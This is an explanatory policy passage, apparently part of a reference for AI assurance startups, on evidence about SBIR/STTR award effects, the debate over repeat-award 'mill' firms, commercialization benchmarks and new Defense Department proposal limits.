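### What the National Academies found

In a 2026 review, the National Academies examined more winners but did not use the rankings of losing proposals. They compared 5,919 firms that won Defense Department awards between 2012 and 2020 with 34,351 other small federal research contractors. All the differences below are correlations.

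| Result | Award winners | Other contractors | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private financing | 18% | 6% | 9 points |
| At least one patent | 34% | 7% | About 23 points |

Award winners were also twice as likely to be bought by another company. The committee adjusted the financing and patent gaps for factors such as firm age, size, location and industry, but could not adjust for commercial ambition. Many research contractors may never look for an investor or apply for a patent, whereas SBIR asks every applicant for a plan to sell its technology.

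The adjusted financing gap happens to match the 9-point effect in Howell's Energy Department study. The match does not confirm that effect, because the committee compared winners with other contractors, while Howell compared them with firms that had narrowly lost.

The committee also reported that large defense contractors cited 8.5 percent of awardees' patents that credited defense SBIR or STTR money, compared with 3 percent of the same awardees' patents without federal support. But only 271 patents credited the programs, so the 8.5 percent represents about 23 patents.

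The National Academies found that firms with SBIR or STTR awards make up nearly one-third of participants in defense research and development, and its committee calls the programs a gateway for small firms. The finding is consistent with GAO's evidence that open topics reached many newcomers, but some of these firms would presumably have entered by another route.

### Why an award might help

An award pays for work a firm might not otherwise be able to afford, and that work can produce evidence such as a tested prototype or a customer's interest. Investors and buyers might also treat the award itself as a sign of quality, since experts chose the firm. Lerner and Kegler call this the certification hypothesis in *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*. They explain that investors have trouble judging young technology companies, so a trusted endorsement could make them more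 willing to invest.

Lerner's 1999 result on multiple awards fits this idea. A firm's fifth award should still pay for useful research, but as an endorsement it adds little to what investors already know.

Howell, however, concluded that certification probably does not explain the Energy Department results. According to ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, Howell's explanation is that Phase I reduces investors' uncertainty about the technology by paying for proof-of-concept work. ITIF itself also gives some credit to the review process. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money, which supports Howell's view, although an unknown firm might also gain the most from an endorsement.

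The Air Force comparison is a better test because conventional and open awards used the same review process and sometimes the same reviewers. Conventional awards also paid about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for open ones. If money or the approval of Air Force experts were enough to attract investors, conventional winners should have done at least as well as open winners.

Open winners had to look for an Air Force partner interested in their product, which they were often already developing for commercial customers. Howell and colleagues suggest that this gave them evidence of a large potential customer to show investors. A later increase in the open award from $50,000 to $75,000 did not meaningfully change the results.

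The prospect of more money may still have mattered, since an investor could reasonably have seen the small Phase I award as a step toward a much larger one. Phase II awards averaged about $830,000, and about half of applicants won one. Every applicant that had raised venture capital in the year after Phase I was successful.

On balance, the evidence suggests that an award helps a firm more through the work it makes possible than through the prestige of winning. For Energy Department awards, that work was mostly technical testing, and for Air Force awards, it was the search for a customer. Investors are therefore likely to care more about the drone firm's false-alarm rate and the squadron's interest than about the AFWERX name.

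### Whether the results apply to AI assurance firms

None of these studies isolates AI companies, let alone AI assurance companies. Howell and colleagues sorted proposals into software and hardware, and into 25 narrower technology groups, but only to adjust their estimates. They did not report a separate effect for software.

Firms that already have venture backing are unusual in this research. Myers and colleagues studied 10,603 businesses with SBIR awards or early venture investment, and only 1 percent had both. Even among the Air Force's open-topic applicants, only about 10 percent had raised venture capital before applying.

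An award probably does less to help a well-funded firm raise money. HiddenLayer, for example, had ample cash, having raised $50 million in the month its first large Air Force project began.

A startup's age may also affect what it gains. The Air Force estimates imply these effects of winning an open award:

| Age of firm | Chance of venture capital | Chance of a later defense contract |
|---|---|---|
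| Younger, with four years as the approximate dividing line | +18 points | +4 points |
| Older | +5 points | +18 points |

These figures are imprecise because each group contains only about half the sample. They suggest that a young assurance firm might find an investor more easily than a military buyer, as CalypsoAI seems to have done, while an older company with a finished product might find the military buyer more easily.

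The estimated effect of winning an open award on later defense contracts rises from 7.4 to 12.5 points when the sample excludes companies that the investment database PitchBook classifies as aerospace and defense. This is more encouraging for firms that mainly serve commercial customers. A company that sells model monitoring to insurers resembles the remaining firms more than it resembles a traditional defense contractor.

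The evidence is weakest for Direct to Phase II, the route that suits many assurance firms best. All the large positive effects come from Phase I awards, the phase this route skips. Howell and colleagues found no effect from conventional Phase II awards and had too few open Phase II awards to test. None of these researchers estimated the effect of going directly to Phase II. Doing so can still save a firm months of waiting, but it may not bring the same gains in venture capital or contracts as a Phase I award.

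The market has also changed. The Air Force applicants in these data applied by 2019, before the generative AI boom. An AI security startup may now have a much better chance of raising venture capital than the 9 percent average in that sample, so an award could improve its chance by less. Myers and colleagues also expect AI tools to help small firms move into more lucrative commercial markets, which would mean they give up more by doing government work.

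#### What nobody has measured

These researchers counted investments, contracts, patents, revenue, jobs and company survival. None of them measured whether an SBIR-funded tool made any AI system safer. An assurance firm could improve on all of these measures while its customers ignored its warnings. A tool could also prevent serious errors in a small program and barely affect these measures.

A direct test would follow the AI systems rather than the companies. For example, the Air Force could give the drone monitor to a random ten of twenty similar squadrons and have analysts check a sample of vehicle counts from all twenty. It could compare how many wrong counts reached commanders in each group and how much time analysts spent on false alarms.

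Even a successful trial would not show that SBIR caused the improvement. Myers and colleagues point out that most studies compare firms, so they cannot show whether the program changes what technology gets built or only which firms succeed. Without the award, another company might have built an equally good monitor, or the squadron might have had none.

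## The dispute over firms that live on repeat awards

A small group of companies wins SBIR awards year after year, and some have won hundreds. Critics call them SBIR mills and argue that they depend on awards instead of selling products. Defenders say they are specialist laboratories that the military keeps hiring because it needs their work. The dispute delayed the programs' renewal in 2025 and led to limits on proposals starting in October 2026.

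### The case against repeat winners

The complaint dates to at least 1992. According to the National Academies, GAO found that year that awards were unevenly spread and suggested that frequent winners brought products to market at a significantly lower rate than other firms.

Critics say firms can live on repeat awards partly because applying gets easier with experience. A startup has to learn the forms, registrations and accounting rules for its first proposal, while a firm with 200 past awards already has the text, accountants and contacts it needs. An award can cover the firm's costs and a profit, so the firm can prosper without selling anything afterward. It can then have the same staff work on the next proposal, and a newcomer with a better product may lose because its proposal is weaker.

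Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the Senate's small business committee, made this argument in the 2025 debate. Ernst said that firms with Washington connections and grant-writing skill took an outsized share of the money "with fewer results to show for it", as quoted in CSIS's *Are SBIR “Mills” Truly a Problem?*

The critics' best numbers come from GAO's *Increased Performance Standards Likely Affect Few Businesses Receiving Multiple Awards* (2024). From fiscal year 2011 through 2020, 22 companies won at least 50 Phase II awards each. They made up less than 1 percent of Phase II winners but received 11 percent of the awards across the government and 17 percent at the Defense Department. The largest recipient won 738 awards across both phases, worth a total of $330.5 million.

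The 22 firms had a median of 161 employees, compared with six at companies with 15 or fewer Phase II awards. None of the 22 was owned by people from socially and economically disadvantaged groups, although Congress created SBIR partly to bring such owners into technological work.

### The case for them

Senator Edward Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that capping awards would "place a limit on the best ideas", according to the Congressional Research Service. On this view, firms win repeatedly because they compete well. The National Academies found that at least one part of the Defense Department removes applicants' names, addresses and award histories before review. Reviewers there therefore can't simply favor a familiar firm.

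The military also needs things that nobody else buys. Erin Neal, who works with SBIR firms at a government relations company, said in an interview for *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026), "You're not going to sell hypersonic missiles at Walmart." A company that builds parts for such missiles may have only one possible customer and may not appeal to venture investors. More research contracts may be the only way for it to keep its engineers until that customer is ready to buy.

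The fullest defense is *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* (Gaster, 2025), hosted by SBTC, the trade group for small technology companies. Gaster, who led the National Academies' SBIR studies from 2010 to 2018, argues that the government should judge SBIR as a portfolio in which a few large successes make up for many failures.

Progeny Systems is the main example. Existing torpedoes performed poorly in shallow water, and Progeny developed a replacement with about $3 million from SBIR and another Pentagon fund. By 2017 the Navy had awarded the company $379 million in Phase III contracts. General Dynamics bought it in 2022.

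Repeat winners also employ many researchers who might not apply alone. The National Academies found that experienced firms averaged 44 different lead researchers on Defense awards. Some of these researchers later start their own companies. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Strengthening the Economic Promise of SBIR and STTR*, research by Maryann Feldman and others supports the idea that repeat winners can train future founders.

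The National Academies' regional argument is weaker. They say that experienced firms often come from states with little venture capital, but Massachusetts, one of the country's two main centers of venture investment, has the second-highest share of awards going to experienced firms, at 36.6 percent.

Gaster also argues that the reformers' own proposals could crowd out new firms, since some reformers want SBIR to work more like a venture fund. Of the companies in STRATFI, the Air Force's large matched-funding scheme, 57 percent had raised venture capital before their first Phase II award. One had raised $2.3 billion before its first SBIR award. Moving money from research firms to companies like these would not necessarily leave more for new startups.

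### How concentrated the awards are

The National Academies counted every Defense Department award from fiscal year 2012 through 2023.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 21,219 | 13,484 |
| Firms that won any | 5,542 | 3,807 |
| Firms that won exactly one | 3,028 (55%) | 1,961 (52%) |
| Firms that won exactly two | 978 (18%) | 725 (19%) |
| Firms at the top | 17 with more than 101 | 8 with more than 100 |

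Most winners therefore take part only occasionally. But the 17 firms with the most Phase I awards won at least 1,734 between them, or 8 percent of the total, compared with 14 percent for the 3,028 firms that won once.

The 2022 law counts a firm as "experienced" if it has won more than 50 Phase I awards in five years or more than 50 Phase II awards in ten. Only 8 to 19 firms a year met the Phase I threshold. The table shows how much they won, and its Phase II column covers firms above the Phase II threshold.

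| | Share of Phase I awards | Share of Phase II awards |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| DARPA | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Navy | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| Army | 17.4% | 8.4% |
| Whole Defense Department | 13.0% | 6.0% |

A chart in the same National Academies chapter puts these firms' yearly share of Phase I funding at about 5 to 9 percent, below their 14 percent share for the whole twelve-year period. The share for the whole period can't be higher than the highest yearly share, so the two figures must have different denominators. The accompanying text treats the chart as a share of all SBIR and STTR funding, which is probably correct.

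GAO's 17 percent of Defense Phase II awards is almost three times the National Academies' 6 percent, mostly because the two start counting a firm's awards at different points. Suppose a firm won ten Phase II awards every year from 2012. The National Academies leave out the two latest years when they apply the threshold, so they would not class the firm as "experienced" until 2020 and would count its first 80 awards as an ordinary firm's. GAO would count all 90 awards the firm had won by the end of 2020. GAO's figure is the better measure of how much money goes to firms that end up as heavy winners. The National Academies' figure shows how much the 2022 thresholds would have covered.

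Neither figure shows that newcomers lose out. GAO scored the program at 11 out of 10,000 on a standard index of market concentration, which means the program as a whole is very competitive. But a startup competes on one topic at a time, and three experienced firms could dominate a narrow topic without noticeably raising the index. A proper test would compare the newcomers' rejected proposals with the experienced firms' winning ones.

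The Bipartisan Policy Center cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the Defense Department's Phase II winners had won awards before. Most Phase II winners must first win a Phase I award, so unless the estimate excludes the Phase I award for the same project, it is weak evidence that awards keep going to the same firms.

### What the performance figures measure

Experienced firms move from Phase I to Phase II more often than others. The National Academies matched the text of project abstracts to see which Phase I awards led to a Phase II. From fiscal year 2012 through 2018, the conversion rate was about 0.6 for experienced firms and 0.45 to 0.5 for others. By 2020 it had fallen to about 0.4 for experienced firms and below 0.3 for others.

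The committee suggests several causes, including the pandemic, stronger competition and changed priorities. The Air Force was also issuing many small Phase I awards at the time, and it could not have funded a prototype for each. The data end in 2023, so some later projects may have needed more time.

The rate at which a firm converts Phase I awards into Phase II awards is poor evidence of commercial success, since a Phase II award is more SBIR money. A firm that turns 60 of 100 studies into prototypes and sells none of them has a conversion rate of 0.6. The rate also can't settle the argument between critics and defenders, because a high one could reflect skill at writing proposals, as critics would expect, or skill at engineering, as defenders would.

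A lack of sales doesn't prove that the work was bad. Defense officials told GAO that the department often declines to buy successful SBIR technology because its needs or budget have changed during the project.

#### Sales and investment

GAO compared what firms reported earning from their SBIR work for each dollar of Phase II money.

| Source of money | Firms with 16–49 Phase II awards | Firms with 50 or more |
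|---|---|---|
| Defense Department sales and investment | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Private sales and investment | $0.32 | $0.19 |
| Federal Phase III awards | $0.26 | $0.17 |
| Other federal sales and investment | $0.17 | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.15 | $0.89 |

Gaster points to the Defense Department row as evidence that the firms with the most awards return more to the military. But GAO lists Phase III awards in a separate row, and the Defense Department probably made most of them. Adding the two rows gives $0.66 for the firms with fewer awards and $0.62 for those with the most, so the advantage may not exist.

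The table can't show whether a startup would have used the money better. GAO's comparison group is 126 firms that had each won at least 16 Phase II awards, because firms with fewer awards don't have to report their sales. Firms also supply the sales figures themselves, and the Small Business Administration does little to check them, according to Gaster.

CSIS instead used contract records to compare 69 firms that had won at least 50 Defense Phase II awards since 1983 with firms that had won three to nine. Within five years of their first award, 71 percent of the frequent winners had a defense contract of at least $50,000 outside SBIR, compared with 44 percent of the less frequent winners. The median frequent winner earned about 50 cents from such contracts for every SBIR dollar, while the median less frequent winner earned 16 cents.

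This is good evidence against the claim that heavy winners rarely sell to the military. It is weaker evidence that SBIR made them successful, because 59 percent already held a defense contract before their first recorded award, at least twice the rate in the other group. The contracts could also be for work unrelated to the SBIR awards. And the median heavy winner still received only 50 cents from other defense contracts for every dollar from SBIR.

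Results for the largest winners also vary widely. Gaster lists 25 firms that received $2.27 billion from Defense SBIR awards and earned $5.92 billion from other defense contracts and subcontracts, or $2.61 per SBIR dollar. Progeny earned 35 percent of the $5.92 billion, and without it the figure falls to $1.76 per SBIR dollar. The median firm earned about $1.05 per SBIR dollar, and 12 of the 25 earned less than they had received.

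Gaster would answer that a portfolio needs only a few firms like Progeny. That is a fair defense of the program as a whole, but it doesn't explain why an agency should keep funding a particular firm after its hundredth award.

#### Patents and private investment

The two sides get opposite results on patents because GAO counted awards and CSIS counted firms. GAO could link 3.4 percent of the heaviest winners' Phase II awards to a patent, compared with 4.2 percent of awards to firms with 15 or fewer. CSIS found that 55 percent of heavy winners obtained a patent within five years of an award, compared with 30 percent of lighter winners.

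Both can be true, because a firm with more projects has more chances. If each project has a 3.4 percent chance of producing a patent, independently of the others, a firm with 50 projects has an 82 percent chance of getting at least one. A firm with five projects and a 4.2 percent chance on each has only a 19 percent chance. GAO's measure is more useful for deciding where the next award should go, but it may understate innovation at software companies, many of which keep their methods secret instead of patenting them.

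CSIS found that about one in 20 firms with many awards reported a venture-style fundraising within five years of an award, half the rate of firms with fewer. The National Academies, by contrast, found that firms with many awards were more likely to have private financing. However, their study groups firms by all their Phase I awards over 11 years, which gives frequent winners more time and more chances to raise money.

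### The benchmarks that repeat winners must meet

Congress chose minimum standards over a ban and ordered the first benchmarks in 2011. SBA's *Performance Benchmark Requirements* (2023) describes two tests. A firm with at least 21 Phase I awards in five years had to win at least one Phase II award for every four Phase I awards. A firm with at least 16 Phase II awards in ten years had to average at least $100,000 in sales or investment per award, or have patents equal to at least 15 percent of its awards. A firm that failed either test could not propose new Phase I or Direct to Phase II work for a year.

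The 2022 law added higher standards for experienced firms. They must win one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards and average $250,000 in sales and investment per Phase II award, or $450,000 if they have more than 100 Phase II awards. Patents don't count, and neither do sales paid for with federal money. But the penalty is lighter, since a firm that fails can still receive up to 20 new Phase I and Direct to Phase II awards from each agency that year.

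The National Academies objected that a firm could sell its technology to the Army, as the program intended, and get no credit for it. The Small Business Administration (SBA) has since written a rule that counts such sales. SBA's *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), a notice published on 2 September, applies to firms with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years. At least 33 percent of their revenue over three years must come from outside Phases I and II for the fiscal year 2027 assessment, and at least 50 percent from 2028.

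The new test replaces the choice between sales and patents. The agency took comments until 31 October and set an effective date of 15 November, so a firm close to the limit should check the final terms on SBIR.gov.

#### A worked case

Suppose an invented research company has this record at the June 2027 assessment:

- 60 Phase I awards in fiscal years 2021–25 and 27 Phase II awards in 2022–26
- 55 Phase II awards in 2015–24, which led to $11 million in private sales and investment
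- $36 million in revenue in 2024–26, of which $21.6 million came from Phases I and II

The table assumes that the 2022 standards still apply alongside the new revenue test.

| Test | Required | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conversion | 0.25 | 27 ÷ 60 = 0.45 | Pass |
| Conversion for experienced firms | 0.50 | 0.45 | Fail: at most 20 new awards per agency |
| Private sales and investment per Phase II | $250,000 | $11 million ÷ 55 = $200,000 | Fail: same limit |
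| Outside revenue, 2027 | 33% | $14.4 million ÷ $36 million = 40% | Pass |
| Outside revenue, 2028, if nothing changes | 50% | 40% | Fail: no new proposals for a year |

The company could raise its conversion rate to the required level without any more projects succeeding. The Small Business Administration divides all Phase II awards by all Phase I awards, and a project can receive two Phase II awards. If three existing projects each received a second one, the ratio would rise to 30 ÷ 60, which passes.

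The revenue test is harder to satisfy that way, but other federal contracts also count toward the benchmark (Coughter, 2026). The invented company could therefore pass by taking on $7.2 million of unrelated government work, even if none of its SBIR prototypes found a buyer.

#### How many firms the benchmarks affect

GAO reported that six companies failed the 2022 standards in fiscal year 2023. Three may already have been ineligible for other reasons, and one didn't plan to seek more than 20 awards from any agency, so only two stood to lose anything. GAO also applied the conversion standard to earlier years and estimated that it would have removed 165 Defense awards worth $27.5 million, about 2 percent of the department's Phase I money.

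The revenue test could matter more. Counting only defense revenue, five of the 25 firms in Gaster's table would have fallen below 33 percent and 12 below 50 percent. These figures are rough because they leave out private sales and work for other agencies, and some of the firms may have too few recent Phase II awards to be subject to the test.

Tougher standards may also discourage risky research. Five of the ten companies that GAO interviewed said they could respond to the conversion standard by choosing safer ideas. A Phase I study should sometimes find that an idea doesn't work, and the conversion standard penalizes the firm for reporting that.

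### The caps Congress dropped and the limits it kept

Ernst wanted to go much further. The U.S. Senate's *INNOVATE Act* (2025), which Ernst introduced, would have:

- barred any firm that had received more than $75 million from Phases I and II over its lifetime, counting affiliates and spinouts
- barred firms with more than $40 million in annual receipts from Phase I
- reserved 2.5 percent of each agency's SBIR money for companies that had never won an award, which would apply with a two-page proposal
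- required firms with more than 25 Phase II awards to get at least 65 percent of their recent receipts and investment from outside the program

The lifetime cap would have removed most of the largest winners. Of GAO's 22 companies, 21 had each received more than $75 million (in 2022 dollars) in ten years. Gaster points out that the cap would have excluded Progeny.

Markey's rival bill would have made the programs permanent. Instead of a cap, it would have required an annual assessment of each firm with more than 50 Phase II awards in nine years, covering its revenue, outside investment and other federal awards.

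The March 2026 compromise left out the lifetime cap and the newcomers' fund, according to Zhang. But the Small Business Administration's new benchmark resembles Ernst's revenue test, with the same trigger of 25 Phase II awards and a lower pass mark. The newcomers' fund was probably the greater loss for an AI assurance startup. It would have been worth nearly $70 million a year at the Defense Department, and its two-page proposals would have cost far less to write than ordinary ones.

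#### One proposal per topic

The 2026 law requires every agency to limit the number of proposals a firm can submit, starting in fiscal year 2027. An agency can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic. The Defense Department chose a limit of one proposal per firm on each topic, whether conventional or open.

Sims, the department's SBIR director, linked the limit to congressional concern about a surge of AI-generated proposals, according to Autonomy Global. With language models, a firm can easily send five versions of an idea where it once sent one, and each version takes up reviewers' time. Sims said waivers would be rare.

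The rule does little to restrain a company with many specialties. The first release of fiscal year 2027 had 25 topics, so one firm could have submitted 25 proposals that month. Ernst's bill would have allowed a firm 25 per agency for the whole year. Neal told Zhang that a yearly limit "would be the death of some of these companies", because they usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. At that rate, 25 proposals would bring three to seven awards a year, while the largest winner GAO identified averaged 50 Phase I awards.

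A limit per firm also doesn't stop thousands of separate firms from using AI to write one proposal each. If AI-written text becomes good enough, the old advantage in proposal writing may shrink, and reviewers may rely more on evidence a language model can't supply, such as test results and a named customer.

Evidence from other agencies suggests that the type of topic matters at least as much as a cap. NASA uses only conventional topics and limits each firm to ten proposals and five SBIR Phase I awards per solicitation, yet it gave 10 percent of its Phase II awards to GAO's 22 companies. The Department of Health and Human Services, which has no cap and uses mostly open topics, gave them 2 percent of its Phase II awards.

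### What an AI assurance newcomer should expect

None of the benchmarks applies to a startup with a few awards, and the proposal limit hardly affects a firm with only one product. The limit may even help the startup on an open topic, because an experienced rival must now choose its best idea.

How much competition a startup faces from experienced firms will depend on the office. The Air Force has been the most open to newcomers, and experienced firms' share of its Phase I awards fell from 12.7 percent in 2012 to 6.4 percent in 2023. The National Academies attribute the drop to the Air Force's open topics, so that share may rise somewhat as AFWERX cuts these back. At the Navy, experienced firms still won 16.5 percent of Phase I awards in 2023.

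There is little public evidence of experienced firms winning awards on AI assurance topics. The closest example in Gaster's paper is a DARPA project by Soar Technology on explainable AI to support veterans leaving the military. None of the 25 largest winners is among the AI assurance companies whose awards this reference describes. That may be partly because a firm with hundreds of awards is less likely than a startup to announce one worth $75,000.

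Soar Technology and Charles River Analytics, another large winner with AI projects, could still be serious rivals for a topic on explanation or autonomy, but they could also be partners. A startup with a good robustness test could supply it as a subcontractor to an experienced firm that already has the accounting system and military contacts. The startup would gain a reference customer but would not hold the award, and it should agree in writing with that firm on who owns any improvements to the test.

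A startup can also gradually become a research house. One award might pay it to adapt its monitor to drone video, the next to radar and the third to a chatbot. After three successful projects, it could have three separate tools, each with one user, and no engineer free to maintain a common product. Some investors treat repeated SBIR awards as a bad sign, according to CSIS.

Winning several awards is not in itself a bad sign. The National Academies found that most firms needed at least five Phase I awards before they attracted private financing or further defense money. CalypsoAI's five awards, for example, all funded closely related testing work.

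### How to tell a research house from a product company

An official or investor can learn more from what the awards paid for than from how many there were.

| What to check | Suggests contract research | Suggests a product |
|---|---|---|
| The last five awards | Five unrelated technical problems | Versions of one tool |
| Revenue outside SBIR | More research contracts, billed by the hour | Licenses and renewals |
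| Lead researchers | Many, each with a separate subject | A few, working on shared software |
| A tool whose award has ended | Nobody has updated it | Customers still receive new versions |
| Adding a customer | Requires another team of engineers | Requires some setup and training |

Counting only Phase III contracts can understate how much a firm earns beyond Phases I and II. Soar Technology earned $213.9 million from defense work outside those phases, but officials had labeled less than 3 percent of it Phase III. About half came through subcontracts. An investor should ask for total revenue by customer and type of work, and check how much of it depends on the product in question.

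A practical test for an assurance tool is to ask the company for a user who has no SBIR money, and have that user run the tool on a new model without help from the company's engineers. If the drone firm's monitor needs three months of custom work for every new camera, the firm is selling research rather than a product.

An official may still prefer a firm that lives on research contracts. For its runtime assurance topic, the Air Force asked for a study of failures in one kind of aircraft software, and a team with long experience of such software might do that better than a startup with a more polished product. The official should budget for someone to maintain the result, because the research firm may have moved its engineers to its next contract.
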